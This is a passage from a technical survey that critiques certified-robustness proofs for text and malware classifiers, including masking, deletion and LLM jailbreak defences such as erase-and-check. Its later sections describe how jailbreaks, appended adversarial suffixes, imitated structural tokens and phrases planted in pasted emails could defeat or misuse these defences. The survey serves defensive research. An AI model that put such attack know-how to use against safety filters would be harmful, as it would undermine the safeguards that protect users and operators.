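A perturbation set may include inputs whose true label has changed, as in the earlier swap of "worse" for "better". A model certified on such a set is too stable, because it keeps the same prediction even when the label changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

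The researchers tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried to turn one digit into another within that limit. An automated attack slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the one nearest to the original and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images.

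People saw a different digit from the original in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automated images. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of the automated images (the paper's introduction says 60%) and 12% of the handmade ones, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it guarantees that the network will still label an image as a 3 after the attacker has changed it into a 5.

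Training for robustness made this problem worse. At a smaller limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose digit had changed, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. The sample was small because the automated attack succeeded on only 21 of 100 images at that limit, but other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because the test set contains no such images. The test set may also contain clues that are stable and predictive within it but have little to do with the real task. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 and survives pixel changes of 0.4, but isn't what makes a digit an 8. "Varga" is the same kind of clue in the made-up film review.

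Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance measure, which would solve the problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another, so one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image by choosing the nearest example. Making a substitution list is difficult for much the same reason, because its maker can't be sure that it preserves sentiment without knowing the sentiment of every version of a text it allows.

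### Whether substitutions keep the meaning

Jia and colleagues relied on the human check in the 2018 attack paper, where judges found that the altered texts resembled the originals and kept their labels. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that asking about similarity is a mistake, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed, as with "a good film" and "a bad film." The paper proposes asking judges to rate from 1 to 5 how well the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting only texts whose average rating is above a minimum.

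Not everyone has adopted this. *DA^3* (2023) had three judges rate 50 pairs of texts from each of two collections as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. The texts from its new attack scored better than those from TextFooler, an older word-substitution attack, but the objection to asking judges about similarity still applies.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and asked people to judge sentiment. All the attacks lost some of the original sentiment in fooling the classifier, and the paper says that they in a way "cheat" by flipping it. When the sentiment has flipped, a classifier may well be right to change its answer. Small typos seem less likely to change the sentiment. In a check by Pruthi and colleagues, 48 of 50 misspelled reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

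These studies can't settle whether a whole perturbation set is safe. Attacks search for texts that change the classifier's answer, so they probably find changed meanings more often than random substitutions would, but a certificate covers every combination, including the worst. The handmade digits show that a person looking for a changed label can find one far more often than an automated search does. For text, researchers could ask people to reverse a review's sentiment using only the permitted substitutes.

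### Features an attacker cannot afford to change

A recognised defence in malware detection is to rely on features the attacker can't change. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied malicious PDF detectors. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from doing harm. One example is the part of a file's structure that runs a script when someone opens the file. An attacker who removes it may get past the detector, but the file no longer works as malware.

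A detector that uses this feature resembles Model B, which got its certificate by relying on "Varga", but the two features are fixed for different reasons. The main attack in the malware study, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, then runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it is still harmful. What the attacker can change therefore depends on how PDF files work. "Varga" is fixed only because it isn't on the evaluator's list, and a real attacker could write "the director" instead. Relying on "Varga" is therefore a shortcut, whereas relying on a feature that real attackers can't change is a sound defence.

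Getting this restriction right can improve real security. One detector, which used 6,087 features of file structure, initially withstood EvadeML on only 16% of 100 malicious test files. Tong and colleagues raised this to 62% by retraining the detector against a simplified attack that could change any feature, and to 96% by retraining it against EvadeML itself. They report that the simplified attack also became effective for training such detectors once they barred it from changing conserved features. The smaller perturbation set gave better protection because the excluded changes would have broken the malware.

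Discarding information can also improve robustness. Another detector used numerical features of a file's content and withstood only 2% of the attacks. When Tong and colleagues recorded only whether each number was zero, the detector withstood all of the attacks without retraining and still separated harmful from harmless files almost perfectly on ordinary test data.

Conserved features are hard to find from data alone. Many statistical signs of malware, such as a missing author name, reflect the attacker's laziness and are easy for the attacker to fix, while a conserved feature may be just as common in harmless files as in malware. Researchers can identify a conserved feature by altering a file and running it, but for a film review or a spam email they have to ask readers whether the altered text still serves its purpose.

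A detector can miss even a conserved feature. PDF lets an author write the letters of a name as numerical codes, so "/JS", which marks a script, can become "/#4a#53". The script still runs, but the content-based detector's feature extractor did not recognise the encoded name. A feature therefore has to keep the same form in the detector's input, as well as the same function in the file.

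## Proofs about deleting words: by fixed rule, by a model or at random

Deleting words before classification can make a certificate worthless, depending on how many of the remaining words an attacker can alter with one change to the original text.

### Carrying a certificate back through a filter

Suppose an input filter shortens a text, and a certificate of radius r holds for the shortened version. The attacker changes the original text, so the certificate is useful only if small changes to the original cause only small changes to the shortened version.

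Suppose one change to the original text never causes more than k changes in the shortened text. Then d changes to the original cause at most kd, and the certificate still applies if kd is no larger than r, the certified radius on the shortened text. The radius on the original is therefore r/k, rounded down. With r = 6 and k = 2, the certificate covers three changes. The limit k has to hold for every text within that radius, not only for the original. If one change can alter more than r surviving words, the argument covers no changes, though the classifier may still be robust.

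When a fixed list determines which words are kept, each word is kept or deleted regardless of the others, so an attacker who replaces one word causes at most one edit in the shortened text. Replacing a listed word with another listed word causes a substitution, replacing a listed word with an unlisted one causes a deletion, and the reverse causes an insertion. Replacing one unlisted word with another has no effect. So k = 1, and the whole radius carries over, provided that the certificate uses edit distance.

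With Hamming distance, the same filter can ruin the certificate, because changing one word can alter many positions. Suppose all five words of "a dull and lifeless film" are on the list. If an attacker misspells "dull" as "dulll", the filter removes it and leaves "a and lifeless film". Four of the five positions then differ, even if a blank is added at the end to restore the length. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 because their attacker could never swap a listed word for an unlisted one. If the attacker can make such swaps, the filter can replace each unlisted word with a placeholder. The other words then keep their positions, so k is 1 again.

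An attacker's budget may be in characters while the certificate's radius is in words. In that case k is 2, because typing one space inside "lifeless" turns one word into two, which counts as a substitution and an insertion.

Other filters keep a fixed number of words, such as the five with the highest scores. If the scores come from a fixed table, one change to the text can remove one word from the output and add another, so k is 2 in edit distance. If a filter decides whether to keep each word by reading w neighbours on either side, one change can affect 2w + 1 decisions. A neural network that ranks words in context reads the whole text, so one change may alter every score and replace all five kept words. A certificate of radius 2 on those five words then covers no changes to the original text.

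Such a filter can instead run after the noise is added. Randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the classifier that votes, so a filter that works on each noisy copy separately can be treated as part of that classifier. The smoothing proof then holds without any k, as long as every copy's vote still counts. However, the ranking network must run on thousands of copies.

In the first version of *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested their random-masking method, RanMASK, on short film reviews. In some tests, they used a language model to hide improbable words more often, because an attacker is more likely to have planted those. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 12.9% to 23.4%. But changing one word can alter the probability of hiding every other word, so a certificate for evenly random masking doesn't apply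 when the language model guides the masking. The researchers computed their certificates with even masking and used the language model only in attack tests, so the certificates and the best accuracy under attack belong to different classifiers.

### The masking bound

When a method picks words evenly at random, the attacker cannot influence the choice. RanMASK shows s of a text's n words in each copy and hides the rest, with every set of s positions equally likely. There are C(n, s) such sets, the number of ways to choose s items from n. If the attacker changes d words, C(n−d, s) of the sets avoid all of them. For those sets, the original and the altered text produce identical copies, which get identical votes. No answer's vote share can therefore move by more than

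q = 1 − C(n−d, s)/C(n, s).

With two classes, the prediction is safe if the winner's share minus q is still above one half.

For example, suppose each copy of a 20-word review shows five words and the winner's vote share is 0.97. There are 15,504 possible sets of five words. If the attacker changes two words, 8,568 sets avoid both, so q is 0.447 and the winner keeps a share of at least 0.523. If the attacker changes three, only 6,188 sets avoid them all, so q rises to 0.601 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.369. The radius is therefore 2.

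If each copy shows only one word, q is d/20. Even a weaker vote share of 0.80 then gives a radius of 5, because five changes leave a share of at least 0.55, while six could reduce it to 0.50. Showing fewer words gives larger radii because a changed word appears in fewer copies. The next table gives the largest possible radius for the 20-word review, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Words shown per copy | Largest possible radius |
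|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 |

The drawback is that the classifier has to judge whether the review is positive or negative from very little text. If it sees one word at a time, it can't tell "not good" from "good".

### A shortcut that makes radii too large

In the 2021 RanMASK paper, Zeng and colleagues base their certificates on q multiplied by β, the winner's vote share among copies that show at least one changed word. The winner can lose only those votes, so this smaller bound is correct if β is known for the particular words the attacker changes. They instead estimated β for randomly chosen words, found that it was close to the winner's overall vote share, and used that share in its place.

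An attacker can choose which words to change. In the 20-word review with one word shown per copy, a vote share of 0.80 means that 16 words produce a vote for "negative". The shortcut certifies seven changes, because 0.80 − 0.80 × 7/20 = 0.52. But changing seven of the 16 supporting words leaves nine votes out of 20 and flips the answer. For those seven words β is 1, not 0.80, and the correct radius is 5. The certificate for seven changes is false, and drawing more copies would not fix it.

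The effect on the published results is harder to judge. In a 43-word news item with four words shown, a certificate for five changes requires a vote share of about 0.90 under the plain bound and 0.84 under the shortcut. The shortcut would wrongly give that radius only to texts with shares between those values. The RanMASK paper reports a median radius of 5 on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, when 90% of words are hidden. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) got a median of 4 when they trained and certified RanMASK themselves at that rate. They don't state which bound they used, so the difference may have causes other than the shortcut. The 2023 version of the RanMASK paper has the same headline figures as the first, so those need checking against the plain bound too.

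### Random deletion and edit distance

Masking preserves the length of a text, so its certificates cover only substitutions. RS-Del, introduced in 2023, deletes each element of a sequence independently with a fixed probability p and certifies robustness up to a given edit distance. It handled two classes and was applied to malware detection. CERT-ED extends the proof to any number of classes and applies it to text.

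Deletion also protects against insertions because the noise can undo them. If an attacker inserts a word, the noise removes it with probability p, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original. If the attacker substitutes a word, the noise removes the old word from the original and the new word from the altered text, again with probability p. After r substitutions, each vote share changes by at most 1 − pʳ, so the prediction holds if the winner's lead over the runner-up exceeds 2(1 − pʳ). Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

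An attacker who can only delete words is much weaker than one who can make any kind of edit. With 90% deletion and a lead of 90 percentage points, the proof covers 21 deletions but only five edits of any kind.

Since a lead can't exceed 100 points, each deletion rate sets a maximum radius for any classifier. The next table lists that maximum alongside CERT-ED's accuracy on unaltered texts and its median certified radius on three collections. AG News items average 38 words, while the IMDB reviews and the emails average about 230.

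| Deletion rate | Ceiling on radius | AG News | IMDB | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.8%, radius 0 | 94.3%, radius 0 | 98.2%, radius 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, radius 2 | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, radius 3 | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, radius 3 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, radius 0 | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 |

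Spam emails seem to contain so much evidence that a classifier can lose 95% of the words with little drop in accuracy. Deletion hurts accuracy more on film reviews, because the verdict may depend on a few words. RanMASK shows the same pattern on short film reviews, where accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and to 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing.

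### Why a radius needs an accuracy beside it

The AG News model at 99% deletion shows how misleading a radius can be. A 38-word item loses all its words in about 68% of copies. Every empty copy gets the same answer, so that answer wins by at least 37 points, enough to certify the item against about 20 edits. That answer is right for about a quarter of the items, since there are four topics. An average radius that counts wrong answers as zero would be about 5, which looks better than the useful models' median of 3.

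The median reveals this failure because it is zero, but a useless model can also have a median above zero. When Huang and colleagues trained RanMASK on IMDB with 95% of words hidden, its accuracy was 50.00%, the same as giving every review the same label. They still report a median radius of 2. Exactly half of the 25,000 reviews were misclassified, so the median probably falls midway between zero and the smallest radius of any correct answer. The RanMASK model with 90% of words hidden has the same median radius but an accuracy of 86.87%, so comparing only the median radii would not show which model works.

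A radius of 2 covers more texts in edit distance, which CERT-ED uses, than in Hamming distance, which RanMASK uses. Huang and colleagues therefore also count the texts within each certificate, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. By this measure, CERT-ED beat RanMASK on the four collections with longer texts, while the results on AG News were mixed. On satirical news with a 95% rate, CERT-ED had an accuracy of 92.07% and a median radius of 8, compared with 90.10% and 7 for RanMASK. The counts exaggerate the differences, because each extra word of radius multiplies the count by roughly a million or more, and most of the added texts are gibberish that no attacker would send.

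They point out a different problem with their attack tests. An attack that ran for more than ten minutes counted as a failure, so a slower defence faced fewer attempts. On AG News, the Clare attack averaged 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to CERT-ED, which runs about three times as fast. RanMASK's accuracy under this attack was 77.3% and CERT-ED's was 67.9%. On satirical news, every Clare attack ran out of time against both defences, so their accuracy under attack was the same as on unaltered texts. This result is not evidence that either defence can withstand Clare.

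### Deletion rates that depend on the text

A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be readable, so using one deletion rate for every review gives long reviews a smaller certified radius than they could have. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, instead keeps a roughly constant number of words. In its main IMDB setting, it keeps about 23, which means deleting 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word review. It never deletes less than 90%, so reviews under 230 words keep fewer than 23.

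The fixed-rate proof can give a false guarantee when the deletion rate depends on the text's length. Suppose a rule deletes each word with 80% probability in texts of up to 20 words, and with 99% probability in longer texts. Suppose also that the classifier answers "negative" for every copy of a 20-word review that still contains a word, and "positive" for an empty copy. At the 80% rate, about 1% of copies are empty, and the fixed-rate formula certifies the "negative" answer against at least two edits. But if an attacker inserts any single word, the longer text triggers the 99% rate, about 81% of copies are empty, and the answer becomes "positive".

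AdaptDel's rate changes smoothly, but its proof must still account for the change. For each copy that both texts can produce, the proof takes the ratio of the copy's probabilities under the two rates. This ratio depends only on how many words the copy keeps, so the proof groups copies by that number. It then assumes the worst case, in which the winner's votes come from the groups whose probability falls most. This gives a lower bound on the winner's new share of the votes, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound on the runner-up's.

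If the deletion rate depends only on the text's length, the certifier can check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions without going through individual texts. This takes less than 5% of the running time. The bounds also hold for rates that depend on the words, but the certifier then has to check every text within the radius, which quickly becomes impractical.

AdaptDel clearly improves on CERT-ED at 90% deletion. On IMDB, it raised the mean radius from 2.35 to 2.86, while accuracy fell from 88.26% to 87.99%. AdaptDel+, a tuned version that chooses the number of words to keep separately for each range of text lengths, raised the mean radius on spam emails from 5.03 to 12.35, while accuracy fell from 97.81% to 96.93%. Huang and colleagues describe improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts covered. The gain is smaller than that figure suggests,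 since each extra word in the radius adds six or seven orders of magnitude and 30 orders therefore amount to about five more words.

A fixed rate can achieve much of that gain. In the CERT-ED paper, a fixed rate of 95% gives a median count of about 10⁶⁷ texts and an accuracy of 97.81% on the same spam test. AdaptDel+ gives about 10⁷³ and 96.93%. On a collection of unreliable news, the fixed rate gives 10⁶¹ and 96.11%, and AdaptDel+ gives 10⁶⁷ and 95.09%. Compared with this better fixed rate, AdaptDel+ has a median gain of about one word and is about one percentage point less accurate. The case for adapting the rate is stronger for the longest texts, where AdaptDel's gains are concentrated, and a median can miss these texts.

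The same problem arises with Gaussian noise on images. The proof by Cohen and colleagues still holds if larger images get more noise, because the attacker can't change an image's size, but it fails if the noise depends on the image's content. As Huang and colleagues recount, Peter Súkeník and colleagues derived a valid certificate for content-dependent noise in 2022, but found that the noise can vary only a little when inputs have many dimensions. Other researchers kept the fixed-noise formula and corrected each new certificate against all earlier ones. Each output then depends on earlier outputs, so the order of inputs can affect the results.

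### Certificates for word vectors and positions

Some proofs concern a model's internal representation of a text, which may make it hard to tell which edits they cover. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) offers certificates against synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It represents a text as a list of word vectors and a list of positions. Deleting a word means blanking its vector and moving the blank to the end, while the later words move up. The certificate limits both the number of blanked words and the total number of places the entries move. For a text that fills all n positions, the limit on movement is at most n.

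In an appendix to the CERT-ED paper, Huang and colleagues object that the Text-CRS certificate rarely covers even one arbitrary deletion. Deleting the first of ten words moves the other nine up by one place each and the blank by nine places. That is a total of 18, and the limit is at most 10. Deleting the first word exceeds the limit in every full-length text of more than two words. Deleting the ninth of ten words causes a total movement of only 2, so the certificate may cover some deletions, but an edit-distance certificate has to cover all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore assigned Text-CRS an edit radius of zero and left it out of their comparison.

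Text-CRS suggests a way to handle deletions. When certifying insertions and deletions, it shuffles all the positions at random. Two texts with the same words in a different order then produce the same mixture of noisy copies, so reordering can't change any vote share. The guarantee therefore needs no limit on how far words move, only on how many are blanked, and deleting the first word is no worse than blanking it in place. The guarantee is stronger because the classifier ignores word order entirely.

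Even with shuffling, the Text-CRS certificates for insertions don't cover every possible inserted word. An inserted word takes over a position at the end of the text, and its vector may be far from the one it replaces. Huang and colleagues calculate that the largest distance between two word vectors exceeds the radii reported for Text-CRS.

These limits are easy to miss in the main results. With BERT on IMDB, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of up to 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, close to the 91.52% of unaltered reviews that an ordinary model classifies correctly. They don't give a radius for these figures, and their separate curves show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, then dropping abruptly to zero. The 91.4% may therefore be the share of reviews classified correctly with a certificate of any radius, however small.

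## Certificates for language models that cover only part of the prompt

Large language models can act as classifiers if the prompt asks for a label. Randomized smoothing suits them because it needs only the model's answers, so it works even when a company sells access to a model without revealing the model itself. But a prompt may combine a developer's instructions, formatting and a user's own words, and readers can easily assume that a certificate covers the whole prompt when it covers only part.

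### CluCERT's radius for a shortened text

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses several differently worded prompts to have a language model sort the input's words into four levels of importance. It then keeps the L words that rank highest overall. In the paper's example, a 15-word sentence about an airline loses "airline's", "to", "the" and "for", leaving "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers".

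The method then makes noisy copies of the shortened text. Each copy keeps a random selection of words and replaces the others with synonyms, so "flights" may become "travel". The method groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a majority vote within it. Discarding copies before the vote adds a risk, since an attacker may influence which ones are kept. The certified radius comes from a version of the masking bound that RanMASK uses.

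Wang and colleagues argue that computing the radius on the shortened text keeps the guarantee aligned with "the core semantic content". They tested 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 noisy copies per example. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words.

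| Method | Short film reviews | AG News | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

RanMASK and SelfDenoise had the same shortening step as CluCERT in this test. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that none of these radii measures how many words of the original text an attacker may change.

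To cover the original text, Wang and colleagues would also have to prove a limit on how much one change to it can alter the shortened version. Suppose an attacker changes "to" in the airline sentence to "regarding", and the ranking model now keeps that word and drops "passengers" instead. The shortened text becomes "The response regarding delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern". Every later word has moved along one place, so nine of the eleven positions differ, which is far outside a Hamming radius of 3. Shortening each noisy copy separately would avoid the problem, but it would take longer, and Wang and colleagues shorten texts partly to save time.

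Even with a gap in the proof, an attacker may be unable to change a prediction, since the ranking may be fairly stable in practice. Shortening also helped a little when Wang and colleagues attacked the method, this time with the open model Vicuna as the classifier. The TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time on AG News with shortening and 32.7% without it. On short film reviews, it succeeded 41.3% of the time with shortening and 45.5% without. But neither the paper nor its appendix compares certified radii with and without shortening, so we can't tell how much shortening contributes to them.

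### The factor that enlarges the radius

The proof has other problems that would remain even if nobody shortened the text. Under the masking bound, an attacker can move no more votes than there are copies showing a changed word. CluCERT multiplies that limit by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the model's answers are when the visible words change. The radius can depend heavily on γ, as the next table shows for a 20-word text with two possible labels and five words left visible in each copy, ignoring sampling error.

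| Winner's vote share | γ = 1 | γ = vote share | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The main text gives no value for γ and refers readers to the appendix. There, Wang and colleagues define γ as the highest probability that a text and its altered copy get different labels, across all texts, all changes within the radius and all choices of visible words that include a changed one.

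That definition is valid, but it makes γ equal to 1 for almost any classifier. The proof assumes that each choice of visible words produces one fixed copy. If the classifier always gives the same copy the same label, the probability in each case is either 0 or 1, and a single case with probability 1 makes γ equal to 1. Such a case exists whenever two copies have the same visible positions but different labels, because the label must change at some step as the first copy is turned into the second one visible word at a time. Only a classifier that ignores the visible words avoids this. A language model that varies its answers at random might have a slightly lower γ, but someone would have to establish that for the worst case.

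The appendix sets γ to the winner's vote share instead of using the worst case, on the assumption that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of its label. Zeng and colleagues took the same shortcut with RanMASK in 2021, as does *MaskPure* (2024), another method built on random masking. Wang and colleagues defend it as simple to compute and "stable in practice", but it has the same flaw as in RanMASK, because an attacker can pick the words that matter most. The radius of 1 in the table's last row could therefore be false.

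With more than two labels, the shortcut can fail even if the independence assumption is exactly right, because it limits the votes the winner can lose but underestimates how many the runner-up can gain. Suppose the winner has 60% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and 40% of copies show a changed word. The required lead is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 points, and the actual lead is 50, so the method issues a certificate. But if the attacker turns all the affected copies into votes for the runner-up, the winner keeps only 60% of the other copies, or 36% of the total, and the runner-up overtakes it with 46%.

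The shortcut makes little difference for the nearly unanimous votes that produce large radii. RanMASK's certificates also rely on it, so it may not explain CluCERT's lead over RanMASK either.

### Replacing hidden words with their synonyms

The average certified radius on maths problems was 1.16, which is oddly high. A radius of 1 means that replacing any one word, including a number, leaves the answer unchanged. A model that solves such problems has to change its answer when "three apples" becomes "five apples", so it should rarely have a true certificate of radius 1. Either the model would get the altered problems wrong, or some of the certificates are false.

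The synonyms could explain false certificates. The proof treats two copies as identical if they show the same original words, which is true only if the words filling the other positions don't depend on the words they replace. But in the experiments, the replacements are mainly synonyms chosen by looking up the hidden word in WordNet, a dictionary of related words, or in lists of words with similar vectors.

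Suppose the classification of a 20-word review depends on the word "dull", and each copy keeps five words and replaces the rest with synonyms. If an attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant", the new word is visible in 25% of copies, so the bound allows at most 25% of votes to change. But every vote could change, because the remaining copies now contain a synonym of "brilliant" where they used to contain a synonym of "dull".

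Guessing the hidden words from the visible ones alone would repair this step. Another repair would be to measure how much the synonym pools overlap, as Ye and colleagues did in 2020. The problem would be smaller if CluCERT's attacker could only use synonyms, because the pools would then often be similar. CluCERT presents synonym attacks as the threat, but it defines the certified radius for any replacement words.

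### A jailbreak defence with protected tokens

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that it would normally refuse. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the model's choice between refusing and complying. The method divides the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, into a structural set and a payload. The structural set contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the formatting that separates parts of the conversation, and the payload contains the user's request. Each noisy copy keeps all the structural tokens and a random selection of the payload tokens, and hides the rest from the model.

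The researchers protect the structural tokens because hiding them can make the model break down. They also assume that an attacker can't alter these tokens, because the application supplies them. That is reasonable for a chat service that adds its own instructions and formatting around the user's text. But the protection has to depend on where a token came from, and the algorithm's first step is to divide the prompt, with no method given. If the software recognised structural tokens by their appearance, an attacker could imitate them, and the imitations would appear in every copy.

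A token that appears in every copy can influence every vote, so the certificate allows no changes to the structural set. An application that pasted web pages or emails into its system prompt would put other people's text in that set. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* calls for jailbreak defences with guarantees "over an explicitly specified perturbation set". For this method, a full specification would have to include who can write to each part of the prompt.

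The payload certificate covers only substitutions, although Cheng and colleagues say that their attacker may also insert or delete tokens. The proof compares two payloads of equal length, position by position, so it does not cover the many automated jailbreaks that add text to the end of a request.

The formula has a more basic error. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. In the proof, the winner's lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ), the usual masking bound. But the theorem requires only a lead above 1 − 2ρ, which is 100 percentage points lower, and the algorithm uses this easier test.

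A small example shows that the easier test is wrong. Suppose a payload has ten tokens, each copy shows one of them, and six tokens produce a vote to refuse, giving refusal a 20-point lead. If an attacker changes five tokens, ρ is 0.5, so the theorem requires a lead above zero and certifies the refusal against five changes. But changing two of the six supporting tokens can reverse the majority.

As with random deletion, the proved bound limits the radius no matter how good the model is. The next table compares this limit with the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report.

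| Share of payload shown | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The researchers prefer to show 70%, but at that setting even the easier test can't produce the radii they report. With 100,000 unanimous copies and their chosen confidence level, the largest radius it can certify is 7, yet the paper gives a median of 8 in one place and averages between 14.3 and 15.2 in another. The text also wrongly gives SmoothLLM, a rival defence, a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10. In the results table, those numbers are its radius and its running time in seconds, and its certified accuracy is 62.1%.

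The defence may still work well. It cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that automatically searches for text that defeats a model's refusals, from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. These results cover one known attack, and the certificates provide no further assurance until someone recalculates the radii with the proved bound.

### Erase-and-check and guarantees in one direction

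An older defence, erase-and-check, has a much simpler proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* as the first defence with a certified guarantee against jailbreaks. The basic version assumes that the attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

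If an attacker adds six tokens, the version with those six tokens erased is the original harmful prompt. The procedure therefore always flags the attacked prompt if the filter flags the original. Deleting words doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the procedure checks every deletion of the right kind rather than choosing one. A second form of the procedure covers a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, and a third covers separate tokens scattered through it. The guarantee of erase-and-check is a theorem with a proof of a few lines, although Cheng and colleagues call the method "merely empirical".

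Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts before any attack. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. They measured 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task. Even with no misses in 120 prompts, DistilBERT's true miss rate could be about 2.5%.

These figures are the same for every d, whereas certified accuracy normally falls as the attacker gets more freedom. A larger d instead gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmless prompts. A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100% against additions of any length, just as a classifier that always answers "negative" would on a test where every review is negative.

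Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee covers only harmful prompts. They argued that a guarantee for harmless prompts would serve little purpose, since users have no reason to make their own prompts look dangerous. That holds if the user writes the whole prompt. But if an application adds emails or web pages to it, an outsider could plant a phrase that gets a harmless request refused, because erase-and-check rejects a prompt if even one fragment looks harmful.

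The one-sided rule gives a stronger guarantee than a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that if the procedure required a majority of the versions to look harmful, it could certify against additions of at most d/2 tokens. The limit would often be lower, because erasing the end of a harmful prompt can leave a fragment that looks harmless.

To show that their filters don't flag everything, they also tested harmless prompts that nobody had attacked.

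| Additions covered | Filter | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Llama 2 | 20 | 97% |
| At the end | DistilBERT | 20 | 98% |
| One block anywhere | DistilBERT | 30 | 98.3% |
| Scattered tokens | DistilBERT | 6 | 99.2% |

The last result is impressive given how many fragments the filter has to check. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing. If each version had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would reject nearly every harmless prompt of this length. DistilBERT avoided this because its training data included fragments of harmless prompts labelled as safe. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell noticeably once blocks of up to 12 tokens could be missing.

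However, the harmless prompts were easy to classify. Kumar and colleagues got them by repeatedly asking ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", and typical examples concern solar energy or the life of Marie Curie. A request to describe how thieves steal cars, "so that I can protect mine", would be a harder test, because erasing the last words leaves a request that looks criminal. The prompts were also short, averaging about 14 tokens. Erasing up to 20 tokens from the end usually removes the whole prompt, so raising the limit d further adds nothing to check. This may be why DistilBERT scored exactly 98.3% with blocks of up to 10, 20 and 30 tokens. Longer prompts would give the filter many more fragments to misclassify.

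The guarantee also requires the attacked prompt to contain the original harmful prompt intact. If the attacker rewords the request or misspells one of its words, erasing parts of the attacked prompt cannot recover the original. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the harmful prompt itself for future work.

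## Discarding noisy copies before the vote: a proof and a test

A certificate computed from the votes that remain after filtering can be false. Vote filters, such as CluCERT's grouping step, are appealing because noise leaves many copies almost unreadable, and a model's predictions on those copies can outnumber its better ones.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) begins with a simple example. A system discards nine of every ten noisy copies, and one label wins 90% of the remaining votes. That label therefore has votes from only 9% of all the copies. The standard proof applies to the 9%, but someone could easily put the 90% into the formula by mistake.

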